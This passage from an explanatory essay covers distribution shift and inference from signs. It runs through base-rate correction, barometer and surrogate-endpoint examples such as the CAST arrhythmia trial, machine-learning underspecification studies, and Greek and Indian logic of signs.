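A health service then offers the test to a population in which 2% have the disease. Of every 1,000 people, 20 have the disease, and 18 of them test positive. Of the 980 who do not have it, 49 also test positive. The probability of disease given a positive result is therefore 18/67, or about 0.27.

As with the symptom in the two clinics, the cue is as good as before, and a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 18 in both populations. Only the *base rate*, the share of people who have the disease, is different. A model that learned "positive means 95%" in the clinic would be badly wrong, but anyone who knows the new base rate can correct it. For any classifier whose P(X | Y) has stayed the same, Bayes' rule gives

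P_deployment(y | x) ∝ P_training(y | x) · P_deployment(y) / P_training(y)

For a positive test, this means multiplying 0.947 by 0.02/0.5 for "disease" and 0.053 by 0.98/0.5 for "no disease". The results are about 0.038 and 0.104, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a 0.27 probability of disease, as before. When there are only two possible answers, the correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. This doesn't change the patients' order, so a doctor who only wants to see the most likely cases first doesn't need the correction.

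The new base rate can often be estimated without any new diagnoses. If a share π of the population has the disease, the share of positive tests will be

q = 0.9π + 0.05(1 − π)

so π = (q − 0.05) / 0.85. In the screening population, 6.7% of tests are positive, which gives π = 0.02. The method requires that sick and healthy people have different rates of positive results, since otherwise q would be the same at every base rate.

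*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) uses an iterative method that works for more complicated classifiers. The method starts with the training base rate, uses it to calculate each new patient's probability of disease, takes the average of these probabilities as the next estimate of the base rate, and repeats. For the test above, the estimates go from 0.5 to 0.15, 0.07 and 0.05, and eventually settle at 0.02. The paper applies the method to combinations of the label with a second attribute, such as a patient's sex, so the model can keep using the correlation between the two and adjust it to each new population.

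The correction had mixed effects on groups within the data. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group rose from 86.0% with ordinary training to 93.7%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, two of the four groups improved, but accuracy on another fell from 80.8% to 51.3%. This is probably because the correction is meant for the whole deployment population, so accuracy on a rare group can fall while the average improves.

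This assumes that the disease still produces positive tests at the same rate. Suppose that 10% of a new population has the disease, but the cases are milder and the test detects only 60% of them. Then 10.5% of tests are positive, and the formula estimates a base rate of 6.5%. The estimate is too low because the test is less sensitive in this population, but a rarer disease could produce the same share of positive tests, so the error can't be detected from the test results alone.

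### A barometer

A barometer helps predict storms without causing them. Low air pressure makes the needle fall and also tends to bring storms, so the structure is needle ← pressure → storm. Suppose the pressure is low with probability 0.3. The needle falls with probability 0.95 when the pressure is low and 0.05 when it is not. Storms occur with probability 0.8 after low pressure and 0.1 otherwise.

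The needle then falls with probability 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. When it has fallen, the probability of low pressure is 0.285/0.32, or about 0.89, so

P(storm | needle fallen) ≈ 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.72

As with the espresso gauge, pushing the needle down by hand does not change the pressure:

P(storm | do(needle down)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

This is simply how often storms occur in general.

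Even if nobody touches the needle, distribution shift can change how reliably the barometer predicts storms. In a region where the pressure is low only 10% of the time, the probability of a storm given a fallen needle is 0.58. A forecaster who knows how often the pressure is low there can calculate this figure from the same four conditional probabilities. A forecaster who measures the pressure directly needs no correction, because the probability of a storm given low pressure is still 0.8.

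### When only the direction survives

Now suppose that a visitor pushes the needle down on half of all days, chosen at random. The probability of a storm is then 0.41 when the needle has fallen and still 0.12 when it has not, because the visitor never pushes it up. If we do not know how often the visitor comes, we cannot calculate the first probability, but it lies between 0.31 and 0.72. A storm is therefore still more likely when the needle has fallen than when it has not.

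How much we can infer from a cue after a shift therefore varies. Some cues keep their exact rate, as exposure does when only its frequency changes. Others, like the disease test, give the right rate after a correction. The tampered needle still indicates that a storm is more likely, but we no longer know by how much. This is enough to choose which of two days to stay in harbour, but not to determine whether the risk on a given day exceeds 50%.

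We can sometimes work out in advance whether the direction is safe. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, uses a linear model in which the target Y influences the cue X, and a third variable C influences both. All variables have a variance of 1 in training. Leaving out any intermediate variables, the covariance of cue and target is

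Cov(X, Y) = a + b·c

where a is the direct effect of the target on the cue, b is the effect of C on the cue, and c is the correlation between C and the target. Suppose that a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.6, so that the covariance is 0.68. The way people collect a new sample may change c. But c cannot go below −1, so if C and the target are as variable as before, the covariance is at least 0.2 and the direction is safe. If b were 0.7, a value of −0.8 for c would make the covariance slightly negative. The direction is only guaranteed when the target influences the cue more strongly than C does.

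*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) simulates a case where the correlation between a biomarker and a disease reverses in deployment. A patient characteristic, such as a high body mass index, influences both the disease and the biomarker that doctors use to diagnose it. Low biomarker values indicate the disease in patients with the characteristic, while high values indicate it in other patients. In training, 40% of patients had the characteristic. When more than 80% had it in deployment, a predictor that used only the biomarker did worse than random guessing. A predictor that also used the characteristic stayed as accurate as the best possible predictor with the same information. Blaas and colleagues chose the simulation's numbers to produce this result, and with other numbers the two predictors did almost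 equally well.

Adding such a characteristic can make predictions less robust when the characteristic does not cause the disease and the correlation between the two is what changes, as in another of their settings. Whether the same measurement helps or harms therefore depends on which variable E points to.

Removing every cue that might be unstable can also hurt performance. Subbaswamy and colleagues show, in theory and on simulated and real data, that stable predictors protect against the worst case but unstable ones can do better on average. How much to prioritize stability depends on how large the shifts are likely to be.

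### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

A selection diagram makes assumptions explicit, but we cannot determine from the training data which diagram is right. Pearl and Bareinboim show that even records from both populations may not be enough. In one version of their example, researchers in Los Angeles measured people's language skills but not their age, which affects how well the treatment works. New Yorkers have different language skills. If this is because they learn languages earlier in life, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the average effect measured in Los Angeles also applies in New York. If it is because the ages differ, the researchers have to adjust the effect. The records could be identical in both cases, so the researchers have to choose between the diagrams using what they know about the two cities.

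The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a more general form of the problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and has been examined before a certain time t, or is blue and has not been examined before t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after t. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if past cases support extending it to new ones, as they do for "green" but not for "grue".

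Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on which words we start with. He defined "bleen" in the same way as "grue" with the colours exchanged. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs a time in its definition, because green things are the grue ones that people examined before t and the bleen ones that they did not. His solution was *entrenchment*. People have often used "green" to make predictions and have never used "grue", so we should prefer "green". This describes our practice well, but it makes a good inference depend partly on the history of our language. It also gives little guidance about new cues that nobody has a word for, and neural networks often pick up such cues.

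*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes neural networks trained on 200,000 different sequences of parentheses, each shown five times. A network can learn to check whether the parentheses are properly nested, or just whether there are as many opening as closing ones. The test contains only sequences that have equal numbers of each but are not properly nested, such as ")(". A network scores 100% if it learned the nesting rule and 0% if it learned the counting rule.

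D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in practical systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where the best model for the training distribution has to use a bad cue. For example, doctors may mark the skin in ink around moles they consider cancerous, and the marks can contain information that the image of the mole does not. A model that ignored the marks would be less accurate in training. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a model that used good cues would score as well as one that used bad cues, but nothing in the training process favours it.

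If the training distribution rewards a bad cue, two models trained in the same way should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the *random seed*, the number that determines the random steps in training. They then ran stress tests, which check how a model behaves on specially chosen inputs. Models with equivalent scores on ordinary tests behaved differently on the stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

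Variation between random seeds also makes it harder to compare two models. If two runs of the same method can differ significantly, a significant difference between single runs of two methods may be due to the seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to estimate how much this variation raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model outperforms another.

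Recent speech models have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model six times, changing only the random seed. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed mainly affected the order of the training examples and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. The share of words the models got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection used for training, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection.

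When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training recordings from 460 to 960 hours and included harder ones, the random seed had less influence on most of their measures of fairness between groups of speakers, but the effect did not disappear. They tested only one family of models, and only in English. A developer who chose among the six 460-hour runs by LibriSpeech score, the usual test, would have picked the one that did worst on Common Voice.

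## Greek and Indian classifications of inference from signs

Greek philosophers, from the fourth century BCE, and later Indian philosophers wrote about when an observed thing supports a conclusion about an unobserved one. The Greeks called the observed thing a sign, and Indian authors usually called it a reason. Most of these philosophers looked for signs that are always right, a stricter standard than a modern forecaster's. They asked whether the unobserved thing accompanies a sign always, sometimes or never, but did not measure how often a fallible sign is right.

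### Aristotle's three kinds of sign

For Aristotle, in *Prior Analytics*, one thing is a sign of another if, when it exists or has happened, the other thing exists too, or happened earlier or later. He sorts signs by the syllogism they produce. A syllogism is an argument that reaches a conclusion from two premises with a term in common. He gives three examples:

- A woman is pregnant because she has milk. The full argument is that all women who have milk are pregnant, and this woman has milk. If the premises are true, nobody can refute the conclusion.
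- Wise people are good because Pittacus is good. Pittacus, a statesman from the island of Lesbos, was both wise and good, but other wise people may not be. The argument is open to refutation even if its conclusion happens to be true.
- A woman is pregnant because she is pale. Pregnant women are pale and this woman is pale, but people can be pale for other reasons. Aristotle says that this pattern never produces a valid syllogism.

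The argument from pallor relies on the probability that a pregnant woman is pale, P(pale | pregnant), but its conclusion depends on the probability that a pale woman is pregnant, P(pregnant | pale). The first probability can be 1 while the second is small. Aristotle still says that all three kinds of sign, including the weaker ones, can lead to the truth.

In the *Rhetoric* (Perseus Digital Library translation), Aristotle calls an irrefutable sign a *tekmerion* and connects the word with an old term for a limit. Fever is an irrefutable sign of illness. Hard breathing is only a refutable sign of fever, because someone can breathe hard without a fever. Milk appears again, this time as a sign that a woman has had a child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, scholars disagree about whether this passage relies on the theory of syllogisms.

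Aristotle's milk argument guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, and the general premise is false. Some women produce milk without ever having been pregnant, for example because of a pituitary tumour. The argument has a valid form, so checking the form can't reveal the false premise.

Aristotle discusses how to find the right sign when two candidates always occur together. The passage, at the end of the Internet Classics Archive's translation of *Prior Analytics*, is about judging character from the body. Suppose that lions are both brave and generous, and have a bodily feature for each trait. Looking only at lions, we can't tell which feature indicates which trait. Aristotle proposes looking at another species in which some members have one trait without the other. If a man is brave but not generous, and has large extremities but not the other feature, then large extremities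 are the sign of courage in lions too. The man is a conflict case of the kind missing from the lion data. The inference from the man to lions depends on Aristotle's explicit supposition that each trait has exactly one sign, which is the same in every species.

### Elimination and similarity

A general premise such as "all women who have milk are pregnant" goes beyond the cases anyone has seen. Philodemus's *On Methods of Inference*, which Phillip and Estelle De Lacy translated in 1941, records a dispute from the second and first centuries BCE about what could justify such a premise. Philodemus belonged to the Epicurean school, which held that knowledge comes from the senses.

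Only the last 38 columns of Philodemus's work survive, on a papyrus roll from Herculaneum (Bown 2026, *When is 'If the first, the second' true?*). In them, Philodemus mostly reports how his teachers and colleagues answered their critics. He never says which school the critics belonged to. Most scholars think they were Stoics, though at least one has argued that they were sceptics from Plato's Academy.

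The Stoics (the identification is uncertain) distinguished *common signs* from *particular signs*. A common sign can exist with or without its target. Wealth is a common sign of goodness, because some rich people are good and others are bad. Bown takes another example from the later philosopher Sextus Empiricus, in which a man who has lost his fortune may have squandered it, lost it at sea or given too much to his friends. A particular sign cannot exist without its target. Sextus's example is sweat, which was supposed to show that the skin has invisible pores. Both sides agreed that common signs were worthless and argued only about how to recognise particular ones.

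The Stoics tested signs by elimination. They supposed that the target did not exist, and if the sign disappeared for that very reason, they counted it as a particular sign. The standard example in the treatise is motion as a sign of void. The argument was that without empty space, bodies would have nowhere to move, so there would be no motion.

On Bown's reading, this test requires the absence of the target to explain the absence of the sign. Some commentators have instead read it as a test of contraposition, the rule that "if there is a sign, there is a target" is true exactly when "if there is no target, there is no sign" is true. Bown rejects that reading for two reasons. First, the rule doesn't help someone who doesn't know whether the first statement is true, because the second is just as uncertain. Second, Zeno of Sidon, Philodemus's teacher, mentions a statement that obeys the rule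 but fails the test: "If Plato is a human, Socrates is a human." Zeno accepts that if Socrates were not human, Plato would not be human either. But Socrates not being human would not explain why Plato was not.

This makes the test very strict. A barometer would fail it even if its needle had never fallen without a storm following, because the needle's fall and the storm are both effects of air pressure. If no storm were coming, the needle would not have fallen, but the reason would be the high pressure rather than the absence of a storm.

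The Epicureans accepted elimination for some inferences but thought others rested on similarity, such as the inference that people everywhere are mortal because the people we know are. The Stoics objected that by the same reasoning there must be figs and pomegranates everywhere, because we have them here. The Epicureans replied that we should extend only what has been constant in experience. They noted that plants differ even within one region, but nobody has ever seen a beheaded man grow a new head.

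The objection from unique cases was more difficult. Its proponents pointed out that only one kind of stone attracts iron, only amber attracts chaff, and only the square with sides of four has a perimeter equal to its area, since both are 16. There might likewise be a people somewhere who survive being stabbed in the heart. The Epicureans answered that such peculiarities are themselves regular, as magnets always attract iron. Their method would be undermined only if some stones of the same kind attracted iron and others did not. Similarly, anyone who has found the peculiar square can infer that every square with sides of four is like it. The Epicureans said that trials on square numbers had shown this. The trials gave the right answer, but the explanation comes from the equation 4s = s², whose only positive solution is 4.

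This reply shows that we can generalise about magnets once we have found one, but it is less convincing about people we have not met. Someone who had tested a thousand ordinary stones would have concluded, by similarity, that no stone attracts iron.

Bromius, another Epicurean in the treatise, had a better answer, which was to examine many varied cases. The people we know differ in diet, climate and constitution, but all of them grow old and die. How long they live varies by country, so the Epicureans refused to infer from their own neighbours' short lives that a people called the Acrothoites also had short lives. How much a property varies in experience is a guide to how far we can extend it. The Epicureans attributed bad generalisations to examining too few varied cases. For example, an upright pointer on a sundial casts no shadow at noon on the summer solstice in some places, and a person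 who expects this everywhere has not looked at enough places.

That advice helps only with variation that somebody has thought to look for. The Stoics also asked why one should infer from people to people, and not from animals to animals or from bodies to bodies. If all visible bodies have colour, then atoms, which are bodies, should have colour too, but the Epicureans denied this. They answered that we should infer from the most similar things we know, and that bodies don't have colour simply because they are bodies, since they lose it in the dark. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on already knowing which similarities matter.

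The Epicureans could easily misuse this freedom, as they did with the sun, which they believed is as large as it looks. Dionysius, the only critic Philodemus names, objected that things which take a long time to reappear from behind an obstacle are either slow or very large. The sun crosses the sky in twelve hours, so it is not slow and must be very large. Dionysius was arguing from similarity, the Epicureans' own method, and he was right. The Epicureans replied that the sun is unlike everything else we know, just as the magnet is unlike other stones.

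The Epicureans' criticism of elimination was stronger. Nobody knows by reasoning alone that things cannot move without void. The Epicureans said they had learned it by watching things move, always through empty space. In the same way, people say "no fire, no smoke" because they have always seen smoke come from fire. Elimination therefore depends on similarity. The belief about void was also questionable, because Aristotle had already argued that bodies can make room for one another as they move, with no gaps between them. A fish swimming through water seems to do this. Imagining that the target is absent shows what would happen to the sign only if we already know how the sign arises, much as a causal graph supports a conclusion only if the causal links it leaves out do not exist.

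### Sextus Empiricus

Sextus Empiricus was a sceptic, probably of the second or third century CE, who was skilled at opposing every argument with an equal one (*Sextus Empiricus*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014). He discusses signs in two works, both of which distinguish *commemorative* signs from *indicative* ones (*Sextus Empiricus' Investigation of Sign-Inference*, 1988).

A commemorative sign reminds us of something that we have observed together with it. We have often seen smoke and fire together, so when we see smoke alone, we think of fire. The fire is out of sight, but we could go and look. An indicative sign is supposed to reveal, by its own nature, something that nobody can ever observe. The usual example was sweat. People argued that because liquid cannot pass through a solid, the skin must have pores too small to see.

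Sextus accepted commemorative signs because ordinary people live by them without a theory. He rejected indicative signs because their reliability depends on the theory behind them, and the theorists disagreed. Erasistratus took the flushed skin and quick pulse of a feverish patient as signs that blood had passed from the veins into the arteries, while Asclepiades took them as signs of invisible particles stuck in invisible passages. Neither could cite a case in which someone had observed the sign and the hidden cause together.

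The pores turned out to be real, and anyone with a microscope can now see them. Better instruments can therefore turn an indicative sign into a commemorative one. The discovery doesn't refute Sextus, who objected to claiming knowledge that nobody could check.

A weakness of commemorative signs that matters more for distribution shift is that they require only a remembered pairing, and remembering a pairing does not show whether it will last. For someone who has only ever seen cows in pastures, grass is as good a commemorative sign of a cow as smoke is of fire.

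### Three conditions and nine cases

The most familiar example in Indian logic is also smoke as a sign of fire. Someone sees smoke on a mountain and infers that there is fire there, because a kitchen has both smoke and fire and a lake has neither. The mountain is the *subject*, smoke is the sign and fire is the target.

Early arguments of this type were often simple analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic in Classical Indian Philosophy* (2011) quotes one from an ancient medical compendium: the soul is eternal because nothing produced it, like space, which is also unproduced and eternal. A later treatise, which survives only in Chinese as the *Rushi lun*, rejects analogies of this kind and requires a good sign to meet three conditions:

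1. The sign is present in the subject. There really is smoke on this mountain.
2. The sign is present in similar cases, meaning other things that have the target. A kitchen with a fire in it has smoke.
3. The sign is absent from dissimilar cases, meaning things that lack the target. No lake gives off smoke.

The Buddhist philosopher Dignaga, who lived in the fifth or sixth century CE, worked out every way a sign can meet or fail the second and third conditions. A sign can occur in all, some or none of the similar cases, and in all, some or none of the dissimilar ones, which gives nine combinations that he called the wheel of reasons. The traditional examples are about whether sound is eternal, which mattered because some Brahmanical schools held that it was.

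They assume that space and atoms are eternal, that pots and lightning are not, and that everything that is not eternal is a product of something. They also assume that potters make pots by effort, while lightning occurs without any.

| In similar cases | In dissimilar cases | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | Sound is eternal because we can know about it | Undecided |
| All | None | Sound is not eternal because it is a product | Valid |
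| All | Some | Sound comes from effort because it is not eternal | Undecided |
| None | All | Sound is eternal because it is a product | Proves the opposite |
| None | None | Sound is eternal because it is audible | Undecided |
| None | Some | Sound is eternal because it comes from effort | Proves the opposite |
| Some | All | Sound does not come from effort because it is not eternal | Undecided |
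| Some | None | Sound is not eternal because it comes from effort | Valid |
| Some | Some | Sound is eternal because it is intangible | Undecided |

In both valid cases, the sign never occurs without the target, but it doesn't have to occur every time the target does. Lightning does not last, even though effort does not produce it, but we can still infer that something made by effort will not last. Smoke is the same type of sign, since a red-hot iron has fire in it but gives off no smoke.

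Two signs prove the opposite of the intended conclusion because they occur only where the target is missing. For example, if all products perish, being a product is a good reason to think that sound is *not* eternal. Replacing "eternal" with "not eternal" in either argument gives one of the valid arguments.

In four of the undecided cases, the sign sometimes occurs with the target and sometimes without it. For example, being intangible doesn't show that something is eternal, because space is intangible and eternal, but a movement is intangible and soon over. The absence of some of these signs would still support an inference. Everything made by effort perishes, so if sound did not perish, we could conclude that nobody makes it by effort. Being knowable can't be used this way, because everything is knowable, so this sign is never absent.

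The argument from audibility fails for lack of evidence, because nothing except sound is audible and so there is no other audible thing to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument is deductively valid if we grant that whatever is audible is eternal. In its view, Dignaga rejected the argument because that premise had no independent support. Other scholars think he wasn't trying to describe deduction. Some read him as developing a form of induction, and others a form of reasoning whose conclusions stand until someone finds a reason against them.

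Later logicians had trouble stating the conditions exactly. Dharmakirti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher, wrote that the sign must occur *only* in similar cases. If the subject is not one of the similar cases, this contradicts the first condition, which requires the sign to occur in the subject. If the subject is one of them, the second and third conditions become equivalent, so one is unnecessary. The difficulty arises because the subject is the one case in which nobody yet knows whether the target is present.

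The wheel doesn't record how likely a sign makes its conclusion, so the symptom from the two clinics belongs in the last row, next to intangibility, even though it makes infection much more likely. A sign's place also depends on which cases someone has examined. If a collection of photographs contains only cows in pastures and camels in deserts, grass occurs with every cow and no camel, so it looks like a valid sign of a cow. Adding one photograph of a camel on grass would make the sign undecided.

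### Defective reasons and hidden conditions

Nyaya, a Brahmanical school that specialised in logic and the theory of knowledge, approached the subject by listing what can go wrong. Its founding text, the *Nyaya-sutra*, names five kinds of defective reason but gives no examples. Later authors revised the list and supplied them. These come mostly from a seventeenth-century primer, Annambhatta's *Tarkasamgraha*:

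- A *deviating* reason also occurs without the target. "The mountain has fire because we can know about it" is no good, because we can know about lakes too.
- A *contradictory* reason occurs only without the target, as in "Sound is eternal because it is a product."
- A *counterbalanced* reason faces another that seems equally strong. One person argues that sound is eternal because it is audible, and another that it is not eternal because it is a product.
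- An *unestablished* reason is one whose presence in the subject nobody has shown. "Sound is a quality because it is visible" fails because sound is not visible. Someone who takes dust on a mountain for smoke makes the same mistake.
- A *defeated* reason leads to a conclusion that we already know to be false. "Fire is not hot because it is a substance, like water" cannot survive touching a fire.

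Dignaga's wheel covers deviating and contradictory reasons, and the first of the three conditions covers unestablished ones. The other two defects depend instead on what else we know, since a sign that has been reliable in past cases can still be overridden by better evidence about the case at hand.

Nyaya authors also studied a defect that is harder to see, the *upadhi*, or additional condition. An upadhi always accompanies the target but does not always accompany the sign. The standard example reverses the usual inference, so that fire on the mountain is taken as a sign of smoke. Wet fuel is the upadhi because it is present wherever there is smoke but not wherever there is fire, as the red-hot iron shows. A person who had seen fire only in kitchens where damp wood was burned might suppose that fire was enough to produce smoke.

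If an inference has an upadhi, there is at least one case of the sign without the target, whether or not anyone has seen it. By definition, the upadhi is present in every case of the target but absent from at least one case of the sign. The target must be absent from that case too, because otherwise the upadhi would be present.

Smoke is a good sign of fire, but fire is a poor sign of smoke, even though fire causes smoke. An effect must have a cause, so if only one kind of thing can produce the effect, the effect is a safe sign of that cause. But a cause often produces its effect only under certain conditions. Drying the wood prevents smoke, just as vaccination can prevent infection after exposure to a virus.

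Another stock example is about a woman called Mitra, who is expecting a child. All her children so far have had dark complexions, so someone infers that the next one will too, because it is hers. But suppose that she ate a lot of leafy vegetables in each earlier pregnancy and that this diet made the children dark, as was believed possible at the time. If she has changed her diet, the inference may fail. The biology is wrong, but the example shows that an inference can be unreliable even when a search of past cases would find no exception. Every child so far fits the rule, so only someone who thinks of the diet has a reason to doubt it.

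### How anyone knows that the connection holds

The materialist Carvaka school accepted perception as a source of knowledge but rejected inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy*, they argued that inference depends on a generalisation such as "wherever there is smoke, there is fire", which covers far more cases than anyone has perceived. Testimony could not establish the generalisation either, because trusting testimony requires another generalisation, that speakers tell the truth.

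Isvarasena, a Buddhist who wrote before Dharmakirti, seems to have thought that we know that wherever there is smoke there is fire because we have never come across smoke without fire. Dharmakirti objected that there may be exceptions we have not yet come across. He argued that the absence of known exceptions is enough only if one of two relations holds between the sign and what we infer from it.

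Dharmakirti accepted two relations between a sign and what it indicates. The first is causation. Smoke is an effect of fire, so it cannot occur without fire. The second is usually translated as identity. An oak is a tree because being a tree is part of what it is to be an oak, so no observation could reveal an oak that is not a tree. Dharmakirti also used causation to explain why we can infer a fruit's colour from its taste in the dark. Neither the colour nor the taste produces the other, but the same set of causes produces both. He thus allowed a sign that shares its causes with its target, provided that those causes cannot produce one without the other.

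His answer explains why smoke is a better sign of fire than grass is of cows, but it doesn't remove the doubt. To use it, we have to know that all smoke comes from fire, and we have observed only that some smoke did. If we define smoke as something only fire produces, an observer has to tell it from lookalikes such as steam, and can then doubt whether the sign is really smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Indian logic says that the solution does not work, though it also cites a scholar who disagrees.

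Nyaya philosophers replied to the Carvakas on practical grounds. In the fourteenth century, Gangesa observed that sceptics rely on generalisations whenever they speak, because they expect their words to mean what they meant before. He also asked why someone who doubts that smoke depends on fire still lights a fire to get smoke. These arguments work against anyone who claims to doubt all inference, but they do not show that any particular generalisation is true. People also act confidently on false generalisations, as the lender did when granting loans to applicants in Oxford shoes.

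Nyaya authors' advice on checking signs is more useful for choosing between them. They recommended looking for cases where sign and target occur together and cases where both are absent, and then looking for an upadhi. If a doubt remained, they used *tarka*, reasoning from a supposition. For example, if there were smoke without fire, smoke would be an effect without its cause, which conflicts with everything else we know about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the school's attitude as "Innocent until reasonably challenged", meaning that a belief may stand until someone gives a specific reason to question it.

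Both Buddhist and Nyaya philosophers concluded that people can mistake a defective inference for a good one, not that inference itself is unreliable. In Nyaya usage, a genuine source of knowledge never produces a false belief, so an inference that goes wrong was only an apparent inference. This definition keeps the theory consistent, but it does not help someone decide in advance whether an inference is genuine.

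### What each test can find

The tests give different results when a sign has never failed in anyone's experience. The table applies five of them to four signs, and the observer has seen many examples of each and no exception. The grass comes from a set of photographs of cows in pasture and camels in desert, the needle belongs to the perfect barometer, and the observer has seen only fires of damp wood.

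| Test | Smoke → fire | Fire → smoke | Grass → cow | Needle → storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign never seen without the target (Dignaga's wheel) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same across varied cases (Epicureans) | Pass | Fail, after trying other fuels | Fail, after visiting other regions | Pass, if nobody touches the needle |
| No upadhi (Nyaya) | Pass | Fail, wet fuel | Fail, someone must keep cattle there | Fail, the pressure must really be low |
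| Absence of the target explains absence of the sign (elimination) | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The sign is an effect of the target or shares all its causes (Dharmakirti) | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Looking for counterexamples is the easiest test, but in this situation it turns up none for any of the signs. The Epicurean demand for variety improves the search, though it still depends on somebody trying dry wood, and the barometer may pass only because nobody has thought of pushing the needle.

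Elimination and Dharmakirti's causal test show that grass and cows lack the required connection, without needing a counterexample. But they also reject the barometer, because the needle does not depend on the storm, and the storm needs other causes besides low pressure, such as moist air. Anyone who applied these tests strictly would have to discard an instrument that has been right every time. The tests are therefore better suited to establishing what must be true than to making practical decisions, such as whether to go sailing.

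Looking for an upadhi also counts against the barometer, but it is more useful because it identifies what the sign depends on. A sailor who knows that the needle is a reliable sign only if the pressure is really low can check that nobody has tampered with it before relying on it. Similarly, someone who knows that grass indicates cows only where people keep cattle can ask about the local farms. The method's weakness is that the search has no natural end. A person who finds no further condition may have overlooked one, as Mitra's neighbours would have if nobody had asked what she was eating.

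## Proxies that are acted on or optimised

A *proxy* is a quantity that people use in place of one that is harder to observe or specify. A school test, for example, stands in for what pupils have learned. A university can use the scores to predict which new students will need extra help. A school can train its pupils to score higher, hoping that they will learn more. An employer can offer a single job to the highest scorer among 100,000 applicants. The test may serve the university well but mislead the school and the employer, because each relies on a different probability. If M is the score and Y is what the person has learned:

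- *Predicting* the target depends on P(Y | M = m), the distribution of learning among people who happen to score m.
- *Intervening* on the proxy depends on P(Y | do(M = m)), the distribution of learning after someone has brought the score to m.
- *Selecting* for high values depends on P(Y | M ≥ c), where the threshold c may be so high that hardly anyone has reached it before.

A proxy that predicts well can still be useless for intervention. A barometer helps predict the weather, but pushing its needle does not change the weather. The result of an intervention also depends on how the proxy is changed. Good teaching and a leaked answer sheet may both raise test scores by ten points, but only the teaching adds to what pupils know.

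### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Deaths in a clinical trial can take years to accumulate, so investigators often measure a *surrogate endpoint* that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They then infer the treatment's effect on survival from its effect on the surrogate.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for such inferences in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate must provide a valid test of the hypothesis that the treatment has no association with the true outcome. In practice, patients with the same surrogate history must have the same rate of the true outcome, whichever treatment they receive. Leaving out the time dimension, this is

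P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

where S is the surrogate, T the treatment and Y the outcome. The equation has the same form as the condition for stable prediction in a selection diagram, with the treatment in place of the environment.

The best-known failure of a surrogate involves irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these patients are more likely to die. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts that regulators approved a drug on this evidence before anyone had shown that it saved lives.

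The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether such drugs saved lives. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an entry in a trial database, 27 clinical centres began randomising patients in June 1987. The patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first gave them the drugs openly to see whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Only patients who responded entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

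In April 1989, the investigators stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, reported the final totals after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
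| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo. Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The investigators continued with the third drug, moricizine, but stopped that part of the trial too in August 1991 because of excess deaths.

If the risk of death had depended only on the extra beats, and had fallen with them, the drugs would have saved lives. The drugs did not, so the beats failed as a surrogate for the risk of death when judging these drugs. The beats could still help a doctor judge which untreated patients were in most danger, since the trial did not test that use.

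*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug, argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result from patients with a previous heart attack to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there were no direct data.

### How a better surrogate can mean a worse outcome

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, analysed the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises his conditions for avoiding the paradox as three questions.

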